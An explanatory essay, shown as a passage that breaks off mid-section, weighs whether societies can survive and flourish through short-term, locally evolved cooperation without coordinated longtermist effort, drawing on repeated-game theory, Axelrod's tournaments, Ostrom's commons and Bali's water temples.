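# Short-termism as a defence against over-optimisation: can societies flourish without coordinated efforts to secure humanity's future?

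## What the dispute is about

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined the word around 2017. Oxford University Press's description of the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) contrasts familiar calls to plan for decades or perhaps a century with the longtermist idea that what we should do now may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away. *Longtermism*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, derives the view from three claims: future people matter morally; most of the people who will ever live will live in the future, unless intelligent life from Earth dies out early; and people alive today can predictably influence whether those people exist and how well their lives go.

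Short-termism here means acting on the interests of oneself, one's family and one's contemporaries, over years or decades. It differs from impulsiveness, since someone who pays into a pension and votes for flood defences can still be entirely short-termist. Most writers use the word as a criticism, and Roser (2015), in *How long is long term?*, called short-termism a plague of policy-making. Fewer writers defend it, in whole or in part. The dispute is over whether humanity can leave its survival to people who act on near concerns, or whether survival requires a planned common effort.

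The answer affects where money and attention go. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper on risks from artificial intelligence, observes that longtermists increasingly base their case on threats to humanity's existence. Doubts about those threats would make work on poverty, global health or climate change look better by comparison.

### The short-termist argument

Put as premises, the argument runs like this:

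1. Durable societies arose from evolved coordination. People dealt repeatedly with those near them, for their own reasons, and copied what worked; nobody designed the whole.
2. People who pursue a distant goal hard tend to damage the thing they are aiming at.
3. No obligation requires us to pursue humanity's distant future in spite of that damage.

Therefore people do better, and do no wrong, if they look after near interests and make no coordinated effort to secure humanity's future.

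This argument combines claims that several people have made separately, but none of them draws its conclusion.

The closest thing to a single source for this dispute is a forum essay by van Hoek (2025), *A Response to Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar*, which answers a chapter on what a longtermist society would look like. Van Hoek argues that a society lasts because many people keep sensing faults, learning from them and repairing what breaks, as when engineers read dials, clinics restock and power stations balance their loads. Officials who serve a goal that nobody can check for generations have to steer by proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they really want. Pushing a proxy hard enough leads to over-optimisation, in which the proxy stops tracking the goal (the pattern known as Goodhart's law) and what it stood for gets worse. But the network that van Hoek describes depends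 on rules, transparency and mutual constraint as well as local self-interest. Van Hoek does not argue that we lack obligations to the future, and explicitly accepts a partial longtermism inside institutions that can still correct their errors.

The best source for the premise about obligation is the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. In *Against Longtermism* (2022), he argued that it is reasonable to care intensely about one's children, substantially about the children they may have, and only dimly about descendants sixty generations on. He compares this with Confucian ethics, in which concern starts with near family and weakens outwards. Yet he also wants governments to prioritise preventing human extinction, even where the chance of it is very low. He objects to justifying that caution by what may happen a million years from now. Richard Yetter Chappell quoted this concession at the start of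 *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), then found all four of Schwitzgebel's objections unpersuasive.

The third author, Robert Wright, thinks that if people pursued their short-term interests wisely, the long-term problems would be manageable (*The Case for Shorttermism*, Nonzero, 2022). He describes a short-termist as someone who cares about themselves and their close relatives, including grandchildren. He too accepts longtermism as moral philosophy, but doubts its usefulness as a rallying cry.

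The combined argument goes further than anything its contributors hold. It also depends on an inference that may not hold, from how societies arose to how they will last. The inference is fairly safe if future dangers resemble past ones, but if they differ in kind, the historical premise could be entirely true and still give little reassurance about the future.

"Do better" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that a society lasts longer or that it flourishes, with lives and institutions that go well. A society can last a thousand years in misery, so evidence that it lasted doesn't show that it flourished. Forethought's *Better Futures* makes a related distinction for humanity as a whole. It uses "surviving" for the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "flourishing" for the expected value of the future if we survive.

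### The reply

Those who favour a coordinated effort can answer with premises of their own:

1. Some risks could end humanity the first time they come about.
2. Local adaptation cannot learn from such risks, because trial and error needs somebody left to learn from the error.
3. Self-interest pays too little to prevent them.
4. We ought to prevent them.

Therefore we ought to coordinate deliberately to prevent them. Deliberate coordination is cooperation that the parties agree on in advance in order to reach a stated common goal.

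The dispute is about existential risks, which Nick Bostrom defines, as *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025) reports, as risks that threaten either to annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or to restrict its potential permanently and drastically. Some writers keep only the first half of this definition. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022), for instance, treats existential risks as the extinction-level part of a wider class of global catastrophes. The second half makes the term more contestable, because judging that humanity has lost most of its potential requires some view of what it could become. Short-termists have an obvious reason to fear extinction, but much less reason to regret that a galactic civilisation never develops.

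It is also unclear how many risks fall under the first premise. Wright grants that nuclear war, climate change and an engineered pathogen are each very unlikely to kill everyone, and points instead to a recurring cycle of lesser catastrophes that might keep the species from ever advancing much further. Such a cycle would be an existential risk under the second half of Bostrom's definition, but people would still get another try.

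*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, an online essay, states the middle premises most fully. It argues that people and institutions compete for profit, power and offspring, and that success at these is only loosely related to whether the civilisation survives. A group that spends heavily on preventing a remote disaster has less to spend on this competition, so it falls behind groups that don't. The disaster also gives few early warnings strong enough to change anyone's behaviour. The essay says its full model could easily be wrong, and several commenters objected that groups have faced selection for survival before, since tribes died out when their members sacrificed the group for private gain. *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks* is more pessimistic about the same history, arguing that selection rewards immediate survival and reproduction even when this harms the species as a whole.

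Preventing human extinction is a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they help pay for it, so self-interested people would spend too little on it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds another reason, based on an economic model in which people care about their descendants. In the model, a higher risk of extinction makes people discount the future more steeply, and having children does not offset this. Long-term investment then seems less worthwhile, so the incentive to prevent extinction weakens as the risk grows.

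The reply also has a gap, because its conclusion follows only if deliberate coordination would lower the risk without bringing comparable dangers. Schwitzgebel gives some grounds for doubting this. He notes that stopping groups that free-ride on everyone else's caution might require warlike force, and that a humanity so cooperative that everyone depends on one system could perish through one miscalculation. The short-termist premise about distant goals weakens the reply at this point, since it casts doubt on the proposed remedy, though not on the danger itself.

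### Caring about the future and planning together

People often run two questions together here: how far ahead someone cares, and whether they coordinate deliberately. All four combinations of answers exist.

| | No common plan | Deliberate coordination |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-term motive** | Traders in a market town keep their word because they will meet the same customers next week. | Rival states sign an arms-control treaty so that their own citizens are safer now. |
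| **Long-term motive** | A philanthropist decides alone to pay for work that may protect people in the distant future. | A government creates an office to examine how new laws would affect people centuries from now. |

The lone philanthropist comes from the longtermist literature. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad writes that a donor with no prior attachment to any cause could do far worse than fund a longtermist one. Such a donor needs nobody else's agreement, though if other donors see the results and copy them, evolved coordination has begun. The opposite case to the traders is *Longtermist institutional reform*, in which John and MacAskill (2021) regard the short-termism of governments as avoidable and the state as a potentially powerful tool for shaping the long-term future.

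An arrangement belongs in the upper or lower row depending on the parties' reasons for making it, and these can be mixed. For example, Van Hoek says the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, succeeded because of near-term results that people could verify, reversible steps and side benefits. A commenter on *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* cites the same agreement as a coordinated answer to a large, long-term problem. Both descriptions can be right, because one government could sign it out of worry about skin cancer among its present voters and another out of worry about the year 2200.

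There is also no sharp line between the columns. That commenter puts bacteria at one extreme, with each cell fighting for resources, and at the other a world government able to stop any part of society that gets out of line; actual civilisation is a mixture. Acting together also involves more than avoiding bad coordination. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* warns against treating every collective decision as a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which each player gains by letting the other down although both would gain by cooperating.

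Once the two questions are separated, the arguments conflict less directly than they first seem to. The reply supports deliberate coordination whatever the motive, so a treaty signed purely for present safety would satisfy it, provided that the treaty did enough. The worry about distant goals applies most strongly to a state that organises itself around the far future. Someone could accept both arguments, which is the position in the upper right-hand corner of the table. Whether present motives are strong enough to produce the required treaties is a factual question, and Wright's example is not encouraging, because an effective ban on biological weapons would require all nations, including Russia, China and the United States, to open their laboratories to intrusive inspection.

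### Motive, planning horizon and decision rule

"Short-termism" can mean at least three things, which a person can hold separately. It can describe a person's motive, meaning whose interests move them to act. It can describe their planning horizon, meaning how far ahead they count the consequences of an act. It can also describe a decision rule of choosing by near-term effects, regardless of what they care about or how far ahead they can see.

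The time horizon is the easiest part of the dispute to measure, yet people state it least often. Roser found that "the long term" in policy debate frequently means 2030 or 2050, and sometimes anything after the next election. He also pointed out that most voters in 2015 could expect to be alive in the middle of the century, so their rational self-interest already extended that far. By that reasoning, purely ethical reasons for considering the future become necessary only later than people suppose. The sensible horizon depends on the task, from a couple of months for a single event to tens of thousands of years for nuclear waste.

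A change of horizon can transform a calculation while the rule stays fixed. Suppose that a measure has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity, and that the rule is to maximise the expected number of lives saved. If we count only ten billion people now alive, the measure is worth ten lives. To convey how longtermists reason, Schwitzgebel multiplies ten billion lives by a hundred million years, gets 10<sup>18</sup>, and values the same chance at a billion lives. (His product is really in years of life. At eighty years each it comes to about twelve million lives, which is still more than a million times the first answer.)

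A planner can also keep the long horizon and change the decision rule. They might satisfice, choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best, or they might refuse to let speculation about distant centuries settle any decision. Schwitzgebel recommends something close to the second. He is happy for people to imagine the million-year future and care about it somewhat, but he wants practical decisions to rest on people alive now and the next several decades to a hundred years. One of his readers, who leans towards longtermism, suggested in the comments that a nearer focus may be the best way to operate even if longtermism is correct, so long as we remain deeply uncertain about distant effects.

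Critics of over-optimisation object to the rule of pushing a proxy as far as it will go. It is not obvious that caring only about one's contemporaries would protect anyone from that.

### What longtermists claim, and what they claim we owe

Longtermism is the view that the future is *a* key priority. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions we face now. Its defenders differ on its scope. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley claim in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that impact on the long-run future is the most important feature of our actions in many situations. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, limits the claim to at least some of the most important decisions, though he calls it simply "longtermism". A handout by the philosopher Katie Steele (2022) includes a still weaker version, which requires moral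 assessment to take account of even very distant consequences but leaves open how much an extra future life is worth.

These differences matter for the short-termist case because a critic can easily end up arguing against a stronger view than the one proposed. As Greaves and Tarsney describe them in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, the standard arguments for longtermism concern a small set of risks and a small set of choices, in which spending a little more now would do a great deal of good. Many longtermists are drawn to a wider view, on which the far future determines the value of our options in nearly every choice for decades to come. Only acting on the wider view would come close to reorganising a society around a distant goal. An argument that such a society would ruin itself is therefore no objection to spending more on, say, preventing pandemics.

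The remaining distinction is between what is best and what is obligatory. Philosophers call claims about what is best axiological and claims about what is obligatory deontic. EA Forum's entry on longtermism distinguishes an axiological version, on which influencing the long-term future is among the most valuable things we can do, from a deontic version, on which it is among the things we have most reason to do. An act can be best without being a duty, as giving away nine-tenths of one's income might be. So a short-termist can accept the longtermist's estimate of what would be best and still deny any obligation to pursue the distant future. To establish a duty, the longtermist needs a further argument. Charlotte Franziska Unruh's chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* is titled *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*. One could agree that there is no such duty and still think that people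 must not let humanity die out, since a duty to prevent ruin demands far less than a duty to bring about the best.

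## How people cooperate without a common plan

The first short-termist premise is that durable societies arose without anyone designing them as a whole. To support it, short-termists need to explain how people cooperate without a plan. Game theorists, economists and anthropologists have worked out several ways this could happen, the simplest of which requires only two people who expect to meet again.

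### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two traders exchange goods every week, and each can deal honestly or cheat. If both are honest, each gets a payoff R. If both cheat, each gets P. If only one cheats, the cheat gets T and the victim gets S. This is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, because whatever one trader does, the other does better by cheating. Self-interested traders who meet only once will both cheat and get P, although both would prefer R.

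Now let the meetings continue with no fixed end, and let each trader follow a rule of permanent retaliation: deal honestly until the other cheats, then cheat for ever. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a trader gives to next week's payoff compared with this week's. A payoff two weeks away gets δ², and so on. Honest dealing for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which sums to R/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T this week and P in every later week, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Honesty does at least as well when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), and rearranging gives

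δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the textbook payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At that weight, honesty and cheating are both worth 6. At a weight of 0.3, honesty is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4, so cooperation collapses.

The weight on a future payoff is a person's patience multiplied by the chance of meeting again. If a trader values next week's payoff at 90 per cent of this week's, but sees only an even chance that the customer will return, the weight is 0.45 and the trader will cheat.

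Even entirely selfish cooperation needs some concern for the future, because repetition gives no reason to cooperate to someone who considers only today's payoff. The concern can be slight when rounds are frequent. At a weight of 0.5, where each round counts half as much as the one before, the first five rounds carry 97 per cent of the total, which in weekly trade means a planning horizon of about a month. If thirty years pass between rounds, the same threshold is much more demanding, since people must discount the future by no more than about 2.3 per cent a year and be certain that the next round will come. Repetition therefore helps the short-termist a great deal where people deal with each other often, and much less where the consequences take a generation to arrive.

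Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but not certain. If each trader expects the other to cheat, cheating is the best reply, so even two patient traders can keep cheating each other. Knowing which round is last also undermines cooperation, because nobody can retaliate after it. Both traders then cheat in the last round, which leaves no cooperation to protect in the round before, so they cheat then too, and so on back to the first round. Real people don't follow this reasoning so exactly, but *Cooperation in large-scale human societies* (Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann, 2021) cites experiments in which the level of cooperation depended on whether players knew when the game would end.

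Permanent retaliation is also a harsh rule, since one misunderstanding ends cooperation for good. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for better rules by inviting researchers to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game against one another. In his first tournament, fourteen entries and a program that moved at random played matches of 200 rounds. Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat, the simplest entry, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod published the result and ran a second tournament with 62 entries. The entrants knew what had won the first time but not how long each match would last, and tit for tat won again.

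In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success in his computer tournaments to four properties: it never cheats first, retaliates at once, forgives as soon as the other player cooperates, and is easy to understand. It cannot outscore its partner in any single match, but it won overall because it drew other programs into long runs of mutual cooperation, while aggressive programs lowered each other's scores.

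The ranking depended on which rules were entered. Axelrod calculated that a more forgiving rule, which retaliates only after two betrayals in a row, would have won the first tournament, but it finished well down the list when someone entered it in the second. And if players sometimes betray by mistake, two tit-for-tat players can end up taking turns retaliating for a long time. The tournaments support the claim that cooperation can do well among self-interested players with no authority over them and very little foresight, but they did not identify a rule that is best in all conditions.

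Axelrod's book also describes the informal truces of the First World War, when British and German soldiers who faced each other for weeks deliberately shot to miss. Their commanders broke the truces by ordering raids. Cooperation that evolves this way serves the people who take part, who may be a small part of society. The truces helped the soldiers but hindered the war plans of both governments, and traders who quietly agree to keep prices high use the same mechanism against their customers.

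### Reputation, convention and prices

In a large society, people rarely meet the same stranger twice. Reputation lets third parties retaliate instead. Powers and colleagues describe a hunter-gatherer camp of about thirty people, where hunters share meat with those who have shared before, and people learn who has been stingy from memory or gossip. Penalties range from ridicule to ostracism.

Medieval merchants did something similar over long distances through private courts called the Law Merchant. A merchant could pay the court to find out whether a prospective partner had unresolved disputes, and a merchant who had been cheated could register the offence. The courts had no state power to punish anyone, but a bad record lost a trader future business, and the rules gave merchants a reason both to report cheating and to check records. Powers and colleagues treat credit agencies and online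 seller ratings as elaborations of the same idea. These records make trade between strangers work like the repeated game, because each trader deals repeatedly with the same community.

In some situations nobody is tempted to cheat, and people only need to match what others do. In the eighteenth century, David Hume gave the example of two men rowing a boat, who fall into a common stroke without having promised each other anything. Once they have a rhythm, neither gains by breaking it. The economist Robert Sugden extended this idea to property. On part of the Yorkshire coast, the first person to reach a stretch of shore after high tide could gather driftwood into piles and mark each with two stones, and others then left it alone. Anyone who expects the rest to respect the stones does better to respect them too, because the wood isn't worth a fight. Sugden's theory explains why people keep to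 a rule that others keep, but a rule can last this way without being the best one available, or even a good one.

Prices coordinate people who have no direct contact with each other. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among many people, such as a shipper who knows which vessels are half-empty, and that no planner could collect it in time. In his example, the price of tin rises because a mine fails or someone finds a new use for the metal, and thousands of users respond by using less or switching to substitutes. Few of them know why the price rose, and they don't need to know in order to adjust.

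The price system is probably the best argument that a society can work without anyone directing it. But prices reflect only what people can buy and sell, and most of the people who would benefit from preventing a distant disaster are not in the market. Markets also need rules about property and contract. In *Human Cooperation and Its Evolution*, the closing chapter of a 2011 book, Bowles and Gintis add that contracts cannot fully cover many everyday transactions, because nobody can write down and verify how hard an employee will work or how honestly a borrower will report. Markets alone allocate such things badly, and governments often lack the information to do better, so Bowles and Gintis think trust and fair dealing have to fill the gap.

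### Practices that nobody fully understands

People also cooperate by copying each other. Vallinder, in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution* (2025), describes the theory that customs, skills and institutions evolve much as genes do, through variation, inheritance and differences in success. For example, hunters copy the arrows of whoever kills the most, or average the lengths used by several good hunters, and the arrows improve without anyone understanding why some work better.

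Vallinder retells a case from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. In 1860 a party of European explorers ran out of food in the Australian interior, and local Aboriginal people gave them bread made from a plant called nardoo. The explorers later found the plant, ground the seeds and baked their own bread, but they grew steadily weaker as they ate it, and some died. Nardoo is indigestible and mildly toxic unless the cook follows an elaborate procedure, which earlier generations had developed by trial and error. Even a clever newcomer who saw the procedure could easily miss which steps mattered. The case gives anyone who wants to redesign a society a good reason to be careful with customs that look pointless.

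Copying earlier generations is less useful when conditions change. In a model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson that Vallinder describes, people choose between farming, which suits a wet environment, and foraging, which suits a dry one. They can rely on their own observations, which are sometimes wrong, or imitate the previous generation. Mostly imitating works best if people seldom move to a different environment, but imitation is worthless if they move so often that they can learn nothing from their parents' experience. Inherited practice is therefore a good guide to conditions like those in which it developed, but the theory gives no reason to rely on it against a danger that no earlier generation has faced.

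Selection among groups is supposed to explain how cooperation grew beyond the family. A community can sustain almost any custom, even one that benefits nobody, by punishing those who break it, so punishment alone doesn't explain why useful customs spread. According to Vallinder, Henrich's explanation is that groups compete in five ways: they fight, survive hardship at different rates, attract or lose migrants, have more or fewer children, and copy groups that seem successful. For example, early Christians may have survived two Roman plagues in larger numbers because their norms obliged them to nurse the sick. Powers and colleagues are more sceptical. They quote Sugden's complaint that Hayek, who also relied on group selection, never made clear which form of it he meant, and they find much the same vagueness in recent work. The form matters because a custom that spreads through admiration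 makes a much stronger case for evolved coordination than one that spreads through violence.

Short-termists can use Vallinder's conclusion that, if trial and error over generations produced most of what works, people should be wary of fixing today's values or institutions permanently and should leave room for variety and competition. The historian Joel Mokyr's account of early modern Europe fits this. Rival states competed for talent, and thinkers persecuted by one ruler could move to another's territory. But those thinkers also shared Latin, a classical heritage and a network of correspondence, so political division was not the only thing that helped them.

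But Vallinder is writing for longtermists. The chapter warns against trying to fix values in place. This doesn't weaken the case for reducing extinction risk, because preventing extinction in the near term doesn't depend on a custom surviving centuries of competition. Vallinder also discusses the economist Robin Hanson's argument that cultural competition will eventually favour people who care about the distant future, because as long-range planning becomes more feasible, those inclined to do it will gain influence over those who are not. If Hanson is right, short-termists who trust cultural evolution should expect it to replace short-termism. But the evidence is thin, consisting of a few steps in planning ability, from animals to farmers to modern organisations, and a correlation between patience and national income.

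### Commons that lasted for centuries

Sharing pastures and irrigation canals is harder than trading, because each user gains by taking a little more while everyone shares the loss. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which users had managed such resources by themselves for a very long time. Many economists had thought that only private ownership or state control could save these resources.

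In Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, residents signed articles in 1483 that set up an association to regulate the high pastures, forests and waste land. A rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check a household's share by counting the cows it kept over the winter. A local official fined those who broke the rule and kept half of each fine, which gave him a financial reason to enforce it.

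In 1435, eighty-four irrigators from two canals near Valencia, Spain, met at a monastery to draw up and approve rules for sharing the water. Farmers took turns drawing water, and elected officers handled disputes. The region's water court still meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral, where it hears spoken complaints and decides them immediately.

Ostrom compared the long-lived cases and found eight features that they tended to share:

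1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people may take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most of those who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The people who monitor the resource are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise for repeated or serious offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
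7. Outside governments respect the users' right to organise.
8. In larger systems, small groups belong to bigger ones, each with its own tasks.

Several of these features help meet the conditions of the repeated game. Fixed membership makes it likely that the same people will meet again. Monitoring makes cheating visible. Small first penalties avoid the weakness of permanent retaliation, since a farmer who takes water once in a dry year receives a small penalty and stays in the system.

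Ostrom also examined fisheries and irrigation schemes that had broken down or were fragile, and she found fewer of the listed features there. This partly addresses the concern that failed communities might have had the same features as successful ones. The sample was small and nobody assigned the rules at random, so the list is better evidence about what tends to accompany survival than about what causes it. She also studied only fairly small cases, in which between 50 and about 15,000 people depended on a resource within a single country.

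### Bali's water temples

Rice farmers in Bali have run a much larger system for about a thousand years, and researchers have modelled it as an example of order without a planner. The farmers face two problems whose solutions conflict. Galesic explains in *Evolving Centralized Institutions from the Bottom Up* that if they all plant at once, there may not be enough water, especially for those farthest from the source. If they stagger their planting, pests always have a fresh field to move to. The pests starve when a large enough area lies fallow at the same time.

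The anthropologist Stephen Lansing and the economist John Miller reduced this to a game between an upstream and a downstream farmer. If the two plant at different times, each loses a share p of the harvest to pests. If they plant together, pests do no damage, but the downstream farmer runs short of water and loses a share w. The upstream farmer takes water first and so always prefers to plant together. The downstream farmer agrees only if p is greater than w.

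Sharing water can benefit both farmers when w is somewhat larger than p. Suppose p is 0.3 and w is 0.4. The downstream farmer gets 0.7 from staggering and 0.6 from planting together, so prefers to stagger, which leaves the upstream farmer with 0.7 as well. But if the upstream farmer loses 0.15 by releasing some water, and this saves the downstream farmer 0.15, then planting together gives the upstream farmer 0.85 and the downstream farmer 0.75. Both gain within the season, and neither has to care about the other or about the next century.

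Balinese farmers who share a water source belong to an association called a subak. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* (Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside, 2017) reports that a subak usually has between 50 and 400 members. Subaks fine members who steal water or miss meetings, and can cut off a persistent offender's supply. Groups of subaks share a water temple, and a regional temple unites a dozen or more of them. The top-ranking temple is beside the crater lake that feeds much of the island's irrigation. Subak members bring offerings there every year and receive guidance on when to start planting, and their elected leaders then settle the details at lower-level meetings.

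Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer built a computer model of this system in 1993. Each simulated subak began with a cropping schedule, then compared its harvest with its neighbours' after each year and copied the most successful schedule. Blocks of subaks with matching schedules formed, much like the real temple networks, and harvests rose. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Lansing is an external professor, the networks had in effect reached the scale of coordination that gave the best yields.

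*Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017) presents a later, more abstract model of how cooperation could spread from pairs of farmers to whole watersheds. Farmers in the model decide locally, and the balance between water shortage and pests gradually links their decisions over long distances. Lansing and colleagues predicted that the sizes of patches of matching fields would follow a power law, with many small patches and a few very large ones in a regular proportion, and they found such a pattern in images of the actual terraces. The modelled system also came close to Pareto optimality, the point at which no farmer's harvest could rise without another's falling. Thurner said in a statement from the research institute IIASA (2017) that the system becomes stable in less than ten years and "without any planning".

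In the 1970s, the Indonesian government introduced the new seeds, fertilisers and pesticides of the Green Revolution. According to *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge*, the policy required continuous cropping, so farmers had to replant straight after each harvest instead of following the schedules that communities had set through the temples. Lansing and colleagues blame the change for chaos in the irrigation system and devastating losses to pests. Lansing warned development officials in the 1980s, but they pressed on, according to *SBE Nuggets*, a summary by the US National Science Foundation, which funded the research. When Lansing and Kremer ran their simulation with historical rainfall, temple scheduling did far better than the government's policy, and officials eventually acknowledged the damage their mistake had done.

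The planners pursued one measure, rice output, and destroyed something whose purpose they had not recognised. The seeds, chemicals and schedules all changed at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The anthropologist Andrew Vayda argued that the two main insect pests had been much less of a threat before the Green Revolution, and that Lansing had neglected other explanations for the outbreaks. If Vayda is right, the planners may still have caused the disaster, but it is doubtful that pest control explains why the temples had coordinated planting for centuries.

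The models have weaknesses. *Coordination in irrigation systems* (2006), a re-analysis of the original model, found that whether the subaks organised themselves depended on assumptions about how pests behave and how farmers decide. A matching power law is also weak evidence for a particular mechanism, since quite different processes can produce one. *Utilizing Remote Sensing to Analyze Land Usage and Rice Planting Patterns* (2023), which proposes checking the planting patterns by satellite, calls the model "not entirely conclusive". Brooks and colleagues raise what seems the most serious problem for the short-termist, which is that the models show how clusters spread once subaks and synchronised cropping exist, but don't explain where the associations, fines and rituals came from.

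Historians and anthropologists disagree about whether Balinese farmers managed irrigation without rulers. Hauser-Schäublin (2012), in *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*, rejects Lansing's picture of democratic associations that farmers ran without lords. She argues that rival dynasties took part in managing irrigation and competed for supremacy in the major water temple, and she accuses Lansing of choosing sources to fit his theory. Her comment is a polemic by a party to the dispute, and it refers to her earlier work for most of the evidence. Brooks and colleagues leave both accounts open because the written and archaeological record has large gaps. Bali shows that neighbours who copy one another could have produced such a system, but it is unsettled whether they did so without rulers.

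### How much of this is self-interest?

So far, "self-interested" has described traders who fear losing customers, farmers who release water to avoid pests, and people who simply copy their elders. Powers and colleagues make a useful distinction between two kinds of behaviour that benefit others. They call such behaviour cooperative if it also leaves the person who does it better off overall, and altruistic if it leaves that person worse off. They argue that when unrelated people help each other, even in large societies, their behaviour is nearly always cooperative in this sense, because people change the rules until helping benefits the helper.

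Powers and colleagues argue that self-interest and rules that people have devised are enough to explain how cooperation survived the move from small groups to states. Their main evidence comes from experiments. Players in public goods games often start out generous, but give less as they learn what giving costs them. Adults also tend not to follow the majority when doing so would lose them money. The number of rules also grows with the size of the society. The Kapauku Papuans had about 120 rules, while in the United States 40,000 new laws took effect in 2014 alone.

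Bowles and Gintis reject the idea that helping others is only self-interest with a long time horizon. They think that people also have social preferences, such as a concern for others and a willingness to punish unfairness even when doing so leaves them worse off, and that much human cooperation depends on these. They argue that emergencies are the hardest case for the self-interest view, because when a large group faces attack or environmental disaster and may not survive, selfish people will not cooperate whatever they expect others to do.

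In a repeated game, self-interest can keep people honest if they give enough weight to future rounds. If the group may soon cease to exist, another round becomes less likely, and that weight can fall too low. People would then lose their self-interested reason to be honest just when their society's survival was at stake.

As a practical test, Powers and colleagues propose checking whether the people who monitor and punish others gain by it. The official in Törbel who kept half of each fine clearly did. The Balinese case is less clear. Brooks and colleagues report that temple rituals impose heavy costs on households, and that Lansing thought the rituals helped instil a state of mind unlike that of the calculating individual in economics textbooks. Both theories probably describe part of what holds such systems together, but the experiments don't show how much each explains, since few of them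 resemble a famine or an invasion.

If Bowles and Gintis are right, this would harm short-termism less than it might seem. Short-termists act on the interests of their contemporaries as well as their own, so a villager who risks death to defend the neighbours is still a short-termist. It would count against the stronger claim that people need only look after themselves. Bowles and Gintis also give anyone who relies on human nature here a reason for caution. They think that lethal conflict between groups helped altruism to evolve, and doubt that it fosters the wider loyalties that climate change and epidemics call for.

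Cooperation can also be forced. Galor (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation*, describes two stages. First, local ecology made some populations more inclined to cooperate than others. Later, as populations grew denser, warfare, coercive authority, tribute and the demand for public works turned those inclinations into armies, bureaucracies and irrigation systems. In the Basin of Mexico, for example, rivalry between city-states led to pooled resources and tribute, and eventually to the Aztec Empire. Much of the willing cooperation in such cases was within the ruling coalition.

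Galor's essay presents no new data and has not been peer reviewed. It is partly a critique of the historian Peter Turchin, who gives war a larger role. Turchin's data on hundreds of premodern societies contain no direct measure of cooperation and over-represent societies that survived. They also make it hard to tell whether war produced cooperation or cooperative societies were better at going to war. Galor's caution about causes also applies to the first stage of his own account. But if even part of this history is right, "for their own reasons" poorly describes labourers on royal canals, who worked because they feared the overseer. Powers and colleagues acknowledge something similar when they cite ancient Egypt, where despots skewed the rules in their own favour.

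Galor thinks cooperation built partly on a future-oriented mindset. Where crops gave high yields, people who put off eating in order to plant and store did better, and their habits spread. In the repeated game, cooperation also requires some patience. The farmers' patience extended to the next harvest, or perhaps to their children's inheritance.

### Whether the communities had a plan

The irrigators who met in 1435 to approve their regulations coordinated deliberately, as did the villagers who signed the articles in Törbel. Ostrom's third feature, that users help to change the rules, practically requires such coordination. *Questionnaire data analysis using information geometry*, which describes a survey of twenty subaks in Bali, notes that subak members meet regularly to plan planting, harvest and water use. Thurner's "without any planning" is true of the simulated farmers and, if Lansing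 is right, of the overall pattern, but the real farmers do plan.

A defender of the short-termist premise can reply that these meetings drew on older custom, and that bad rules disappeared through trial and error. Powers and colleagues allow for this. They define an institution as a process in which people first settle the rules and then live under them, and they accept that people can settle the rules by bargaining, by accident or by gradual imitation, as with the spread of money. The whole system may therefore have evolved even if people designed every part of it deliberately. Ostrom's cases are consistent with the premise that nobody designed the whole, and Bali may be too, though that is more doubtful. But these cases do not support the idea that people can do without agreed common efforts, because local communities made such efforts constantly.

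These plans had advantages that a plan for humanity would lack. The farmers could see the canal, they learned within a year whether a schedule had worked, and they could change it at the next meeting. By nesting small groups inside larger ones, they extended coordination from a single field to a whole watershed, but at each level the members still depended on the same water and had another season to correct a mistake.

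## What durable societies prove about survival and flourishing

Valencia's water court has settled farmers' disputes for centuries, and short-termists can fairly cite it as a durable institution built by people looking after their own harvests. But "durable" can describe an institution that keeps operating, a species that survives or a way of life that stays good for those who live it. Short-termists draw a conclusion about human survival and welfare, while most of the historical evidence is about institutions. That evidence supports their conclusion only if lasting institutions also keep the species alive or make people's lives go well.

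### How long states last

States have left about 5,000 years of records, which researchers can use to study how long they last. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues studied 324 premodern states with a method normally used to study ageing in people. It measures what share of those who reach a given age die soon afterwards. In humans, that share doubles about every six or seven years. The team's paper, *The vulnerability of aging states*, reports that a state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed some states to last for millennia.

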